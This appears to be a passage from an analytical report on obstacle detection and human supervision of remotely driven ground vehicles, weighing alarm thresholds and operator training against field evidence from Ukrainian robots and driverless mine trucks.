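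The 11 novices intervened earliest, often before the robot reached the planned failure. The 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experts waited longer, which gave the robot more chance to free itself. Robots explored significantly more ground after help from the intermediate and expert groups than on their own. Help from novices made no significant difference and sometimes made things worse. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with help.

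Novices were nevertheless about as confident in their interventions as experts, at 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, while the intermediate group averaged 4.2. Only 19 people gave these ratings. The statistical tests on timing and explored ground also appear to treat each person's four runs as coming from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The experiment measured exploration, not collisions, and when a vehicle is approaching a ditch, intervening too early could be safer than intervening too late.

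Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help when it needed it. This would reduce unnecessary interventions, but a robot can ask for help only with problems its software detects. The software may recognise that the robot has stopped making progress, but it won't send a request about a pit that the detector has missed, so an operator who waits for requests depends on the detector to find such hazards.

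### Choosing a threshold people will respect

A higher threshold would make the alarms more believable but would also cause more misses. The next table applies different thresholds to the same detector and the same 10,000 stretches. It assumes normally distributed sensor errors, as in the earlier rock example, and an operator who misses 6 percent of obstacles unaided. The last column also assumes that the operator stops in time whenever an alarm signals an obstacle they would otherwise have missed.

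| Clear stretches wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Obstacles the detector misses | False alarms per collision prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8 | 500 | 2% | 0.2 | about 850 |
| 1% | 9.0 | 100 | 8% | 1.0 | 185 |
| 0.1% | 7.0 | 10 | 41% | 3.0 | 24 |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 1 | 82% | 5.4 | 4 |

The strictest threshold misses more than half of the obstacles, but it may not be the worst choice. Suppose the operator obeys every alarm at this threshold, but dismisses half of the alarms they need at a looser threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of clear stretches. Both thresholds then prevent about 0.27 collisions over the 10,000 stretches, but the strictest one produces one false alarm instead of 100. Frequent misses might also remind the operator to keep looking.

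Chen and Terrence found that frequent misses hurt people with poor attention control most, especially when they were busy, while false alarms seemed to hurt the others more. If that pattern holds for obstacles, no single detection threshold suits every operator. Letting operators adjust the threshold might not help, since someone annoyed by false alarms might choose a setting that produces more misses than they can catch.

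If the detector is connected to the brakes, operators no longer need to act on its alarms. But if it wrongly flags 1 percent of clear stretches, the UGV would make about one needless stop per kilometre, and operators would soon want a quick way to override the stops.

### Grading the alarms

Graded alarms use two thresholds. The detector could silently mark a possible obstacle on the video and sound an alarm only for a likely one. With the 1 percent and 0.01 percent thresholds from the table, the operator would hear roughly six alarms during the drive, five of them true. The screen would also show about 103 marks, only four or five of them on real obstacles.

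Operators would then have good reason to respond quickly to the loud alarms. The quiet marks would be almost as unreliable as before, but they would interrupt less. They could still help an operator interpret a dark band on the video, much as the boxes in the German shuttle study helped some people identify hazards.

Direct evidence for grading alarms is weaker. Wickens and Colcombe tested alerts on student pilots who had to watch for other aircraft while doing a flying task, and alerts with three levels worked no better than alerts with two. Grading obstacle alarms could plausibly help, but this is unproven.

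### Showing what the sensor cannot see

Chen and Terrence recommend telling operators what an automated system can and cannot do, so that they trust it to the right degree. They did not test this advice, and a general warning seems to help little. Their participants knew the cues were unreliable, yet those with poor attention control still trusted the system too much when it gave no cue. The Delft students knew the software could not avoid ditches, but still reacted more slowly when it was steering.

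More specific knowledge of what a detector misses may help operators when they have attention to spare. The drivers of the four-legged robot all avoided the ropes that its lidar could not detect, but they could see the course directly and had no other task.

Some mapping software already records which ground the sensors have not observed, so a display could shade that ground on the operator's video. A shaded strip behind a kerb would show the operator where to check for a drop, while a manual could only give a general warning about drops. The shading would not reveal every miss, because software can also misjudge ground it has measured.

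The age of the information matters too. Several participants in the Chalmers study did not know when the drone had taken the picture they were looking at. Andersson and Othman therefore propose displaying the time difference between the drone's view and the UGV's. They designed the display but did not test whether it improves decisions.

### Training with failures

Operators could practise with a detector that sometimes fails, so they learn to recognise a miss before one causes a collision. Some Chalmers participants grew warier after the drone's first mistake, which suggests that seeing an error can change how people use a system. The experts in the tunnel study also chose better moments to intervene than the novices, but the two groups differed in more ways than their experience of failures, including their general knowledge of robotics.

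Rehearsing a failure once is probably not enough. The Delft students had each recovered from a slip during training, yet those supervising the vehicle still let it drift further than those steering it. The training taught them how to recover by hand but gave them no practice at the harder part of the job, which is noticing a failure while the vehicle is driving itself.

Training could continue during real work. In the base-rate example, the detector would miss one obstacle in five and a half hours. If the software drew an artificial ditch on the video every half hour without sounding an alarm, the operator would have about 11 more obstacles to spot in that time, and so more reason to keep looking. Supervisors could count how many of these ditches the operator noticed to estimate how well the operator catches what the detector misses. The ditches would have to look real, and the software would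 need to remove them quickly, because an operator who swerves to avoid one could hit a real obstacle.

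## What field use shows outside trials

Published records from ordinary work do not show whether automated detection makes remote driving safer. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 111,000 missions between January and August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media, but that count does not include the distance driven or the number of driving accidents. Mines with driverless trucks keep better records. At one mine, these trucks had about 11 percent fewer incidents per hour than manually driven ones, but the manual drivers sat in their cabs, where they could see and feel far more than a remote driver can.

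### How crews drive ground robots in Ukraine

People still steer most of the robots by hand. Washington Monthly (2026) describes a night mission in which three operators each drove a small robot by joystick for about five hours, at a fast walking pace. A commander called out the turns and a navigator assisted. In the dark, the operators had grainy black-and-white video and aerial pictures taken a day or two earlier. After sunrise, they had colour video and a live drone view. They steered around puddles, suspected mines and other hazards.

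A crew like this is a stronger baseline than one person with a camera. In the simulated fence patrol, pairs missed half as many obstacles as people working alone. The Ukrainian crew could also see the route from above. Newsday describes another operator who first flies a drone along the route to check for obstacles and mines.

Low speed helps too. At 7 km/h, a vehicle that brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops within about 4.5 m, even if the operator's command takes 2 seconds to reach the brakes. Automatic braking therefore adds less at this speed than at 15 km/h, where the vehicle needs about 11 m to stop with the same delay and braking.

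Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, writes that the robots typically travel at up to 15 km/h, so supply routes of 15 to 20 km can require hours of uninterrupted control. She writes that most systems described as autonomous follow preset paths or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. Each additional drone generally needs another operator.

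Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) describes a supply run in October in which software drove 93 percent of a 20 km route and the operator drove the other 1.4 km. Cameras detected the road, its edges and obstacles as the vehicle moved, and the software chose the manoeuvres. The operator could change the route and set the speed for each section. Mukhina's November report of a robot that covered almost 20 km with no one steering may describe the same run.

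The operator's share of 7 percent is close to the 5.5 percent of terrain on which the US Army's vehicle needed help more than 20 years ago, although the routes are too different for a fair comparison. The SPOMP researchers recorded what made people take over from their robots, but the account of the Ukrainian run gives no reason for the 1.4 km of manual driving. The operator may have been avoiding an obstacle that the software missed, or had planned to drive that section.

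### What a scanned route can test

Before the October run, another system travelled the route and scanned it with lidar to build a three-dimensional model. This may help with pits in particular, because a scanner passing right beside a ditch can measure it much better than a lidar 20 m away. The software then has data on the ditch before the vehicle gets there.

The run tests live detection only if something has changed since the scan. If one new obstacle, such as a fallen tree or a crater, appeared for every 50 km of route, the vehicle would have a 69 percent chance of meeting none over the 18.6 km that the software drove. A detector that missed 20 percent of new obstacles would complete the run without a miss about 93 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of exposing at least one miss would require about 40 such runs.

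In a war zone, many of the new obstacles are craters, which a detector is especially likely to miss. The vehicle must also locate itself on the map. If its position estimate is off by half a metre, as Anderson's sometimes was, a mapped ditch will appear half a metre from its real position. Bidochko lists navigation without GPS among developers' current priorities, so this problem is probably common near the front.

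Mukhina reports that the automation freed the crew to watch for mines and Russian drones. Someone looking for mines on the track may also notice a new crater, but someone looking for drones probably won't. In the earlier examples, extra duties like these cancelled the safety gain once they took up 15 to 26 percent of the operator's time. A crew of several people could avoid this problem by having one person keep watching the driving video.

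### Why crews lose robots

Enemy action probably destroys far more robots than bad driving does. *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, August 2026) reports a commander's estimate that robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15. He blames the drop on drones and mines.

At that rate of loss, even a perfect obstacle detector could make almost no visible difference. If robots last 3.5 missions on average, about 29 percent of missions end with the robot lost. If driving accidents accounted for one percentage point of that, preventing all of them would extend the average robot's life from 3.5 missions to about 3.6.

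Washington Monthly reports that unmanned ground vehicles still have trouble with mud, snow, uneven terrain, abandoned vehicles, craters and tangles of fibre-optic cable left by drones. Lidar should detect an abandoned vehicle easily, but it could miss craters, mud and thin cable, so automated detection might prevent only some of the accidents on such terrain.

Losses can also have more than one cause. On the night mission, the first robot's operator was trying to cut through a line of trees, saw something worrying and backed up, which brought the robot closer to the other two. An enemy drone then destroyed two of the robots, and the explosion destroyed the third. A loss report would naturally list all three as combat losses, although difficult driving had helped bunch them together. Similarly, a robot that gets stuck in a crater and is hit an hour later may never appear in a count of driving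 accidents.

Communication problems are another cause. Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, who calls communication the most important and most difficult issue. A robot that loses its control link either stops or goes out of control. On-board detection could be especially valuable when a robot goes out of control, because the remote driver cannot brake. The trials that compared assisted with manual driving did not measure this benefit, because the drivers in them did not lose their links.

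A stuck robot can endanger people even though nobody is aboard. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone* (2026) describes two such cases from October, neither of which would count as a collision. A resident cleared an obstructed path for one robot during a combat mission, and a woman on a bicycle helped free another stuck robot.

### Driverless mine trucks

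Mines record incidents in more detail, and some also record hours driven. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, analysed 998 safety-related incidents at a mine in Western Australia that was replacing manual haul trucks with driverless ones. Over the 2014 to 2018 financial years, the manual trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours driven and the driverless trucks 866.

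These figures imply about 1.1 million hours of driving in total. If the two kinds of truck drove equal hours and the incidents were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8 percent of the time. An uneven split of the hours would make the evidence even weaker.

The types of incident differed more clearly. The most common hazard for manual trucks was poor driver awareness, while for driverless trucks it was the condition of the road, including objects on it, whether or not the truck identified them. Automation seems to have removed many lapses of attention and left more problems with the road, roughly as expected given the limits of detectors.

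A mine's safety records can leave out some incidents. The researchers first searched the database for health and safety incidents, then found that staff had filed a significant portion of the driverless incidents under financial impact. Counting only the safety records would have made the driverless trucks look better than they were.

*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) cites the same study for a much larger fall, of more than 90 percent, in the mine's overall incident rate. Both results could be right, because this one follows the whole mine over time and the other compares manual and driverless trucks. If so, most of the fall probably came from changes over the years, such as better roads, rules or software, and much less from the difference between the two kinds of truck.

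Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also examined 53 summaries of incidents with autonomous haul trucks that Western Australia's regulator published between January 2010 and May 2021. The summaries cover only a small share of incidents, since a single mine recorded 998 in five years, even if many of those involved manual trucks. They also don't include hours driven, so they cannot be used to calculate an accident rate and are more useful for showing what goes wrong.

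In the most common type, with 18 cases, a manually driven vehicle entered the path assigned to an autonomous truck and made the truck brake. Seven of these cases ended in a collision. Trucks that stop with plenty of room are seldom reported, so the success rate of braking cannot be calculated from these cases.

In a 2014 collision, the truck detected the other vehicle but could not stop in time. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes how a control room sent the truck around a turning loop that nobody had marked on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way, and its driver did not know where the truck would turn. The truck was moving at about 40 km/h. Even at the braking rate used earlier, it would have needed about 21 m to stop after the brakes engaged, and a loaded haul truck on dirt may need more. The water cart's driver had minor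 injuries.

Manned vehicles in a mine also broadcast their positions so that the control system can keep the trucks away from them, and a UGV usually lacks this help. In 2018, a worker restarted a stopped truck and drove it into the path of another before the restarted truck had begun to broadcast its position, and the other truck could not stop in time. The network locates much of a mine's traffic, but a UGV has to detect ditches and fallen trees with its own sensors because they broadcast nothing.

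Ten of the 53 summaries concerned trucks that lost traction on wet roads. A detector that looks for objects cannot prevent these accidents, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest that emergency braking may not have been the best response to a slide. Two of the slides ended with one autonomous truck hitting another. Control room staff could have slowed the trucks, but they depend on people in the mine to tell them when a road is wet.

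A vehicle can detect an obstacle correctly and still respond wrongly. In 2019, a reversing truck stopped when it lost its wireless connection. When the connection returned, its lidar detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed still, but it then reversed into the parked truck, according to a news report that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote.

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes two driverless trucks that stopped after a network failure, then both drove forward unexpectedly as two workers tried to board them. Switching off nearby light vehicles had removed the safety zone that was holding the trucks in place, and the trucks did not detect the people beside them.

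A 2019 collision in New South Wales involved something closer to supervised autonomy with a UGV. A trainee was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a remote station when one of them hit an excavator. The mine prohibited manned machines from working in an active bulldozer's lane. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues classify the accident as a loss of situation awareness. Each bulldozer had four cameras, so the trainee had 12 video feeds to monitor and could easily have been looking at the wrong one.

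### Remotely driven road vehicles

Official crash reports for road vehicles could provide a closer comparison if they identify the crashes in which a remote driver had control. Inconsistent terminology makes those crashes hard to identify. In *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a study for the British research organisation TRL, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) found that standards and companies use the terms for remote work in different ways. The study distinguishes remote control from remote assistance, in which the person has less control over the vehicle.

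A report that mentions only a "remote operator" could mean a remote driver or a remote assistant. If a remote assistant had overruled a correct detection, counting the crash as a detector failure would be a mistake.

Exposure is also hard to establish. As of 2021, Kalaiyarasan and colleagues knew of no trial of automated vehicles on British public roads without a safety driver aboard. When a safety driver brakes in time to avoid a likely crash, the event counts as a takeover, so we can't tell from crash records how a remote driver would have coped alone. British guidance allowed trials without a safety driver if the remote operator had the same level of oversight as someone in the vehicle, but Kalaiyarasan and colleagues found it unclear how a company would demonstrate this.

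Small fleets would provide little evidence in any case, because they drive too few kilometres. If remote drivers crash once every 10,000 km and detection halves that rate, then by the earlier sample-size method a comparison would need about 470,000 km in each mode to have an 80 percent chance of finding the difference.

### Why better counts would not be enough

Bidochko writes that ground robots perform best on repeatable missions with known routes. Crews choose when to let the software drive, and an operator is likely to take over where the ground is worst. For example, software might drive 930 km of easy ground while people drive 70 km of hard ground. If either would have one accident per 100 km on easy ground and five on hard ground, the software would have about nine accidents and the people three or four. The software would then appear five times as safe per kilometre, although the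 two are equally safe on the same ground.

Handovers distort the figures further. If the software gives up two seconds before an impact, the record may show a person in control.

Companies also choose what to publish about their own products, and they have little reason to publicise failed runs. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports a maker's claim to a world first, although the company had earlier said only that its first combat mission was "maybe" the first. The 17-hour figure measures endurance rather than safety. After the 2019 collision between the reversing truck and the parked one, the mining company's chief executive said that the autonomous system had not failed.

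OpenAutonomy's *When Robots Collide* (2025) repeats a claim by Caterpillar, which makes haul trucks, that its autonomous fleet has driven 90 million miles without a lost-time injury. The distance is large, and injuries matter more than vehicle damage. But taking the driver out of the cab prevents injuries regardless of how well the truck detects obstacles, and the figure leaves out collisions in which nobody was hurt badly enough to miss work.

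Ukraine could probably answer the question faster than anyone else. If manually driven robots have one driving accident per 100 km and detection halves that rate, a comparison would need about 4,700 km in each mode, or 470 runs of 20 km in total. In August, Ukrainian robots completed about 800 missions a day, though many were probably shorter than 20 km. Bidochko describes Delta, a battlefield-management platform already used to plan and track these missions. Crews would have to record the distance, who was driving and the cause of every stop, and use both modes on the same routes in random order.
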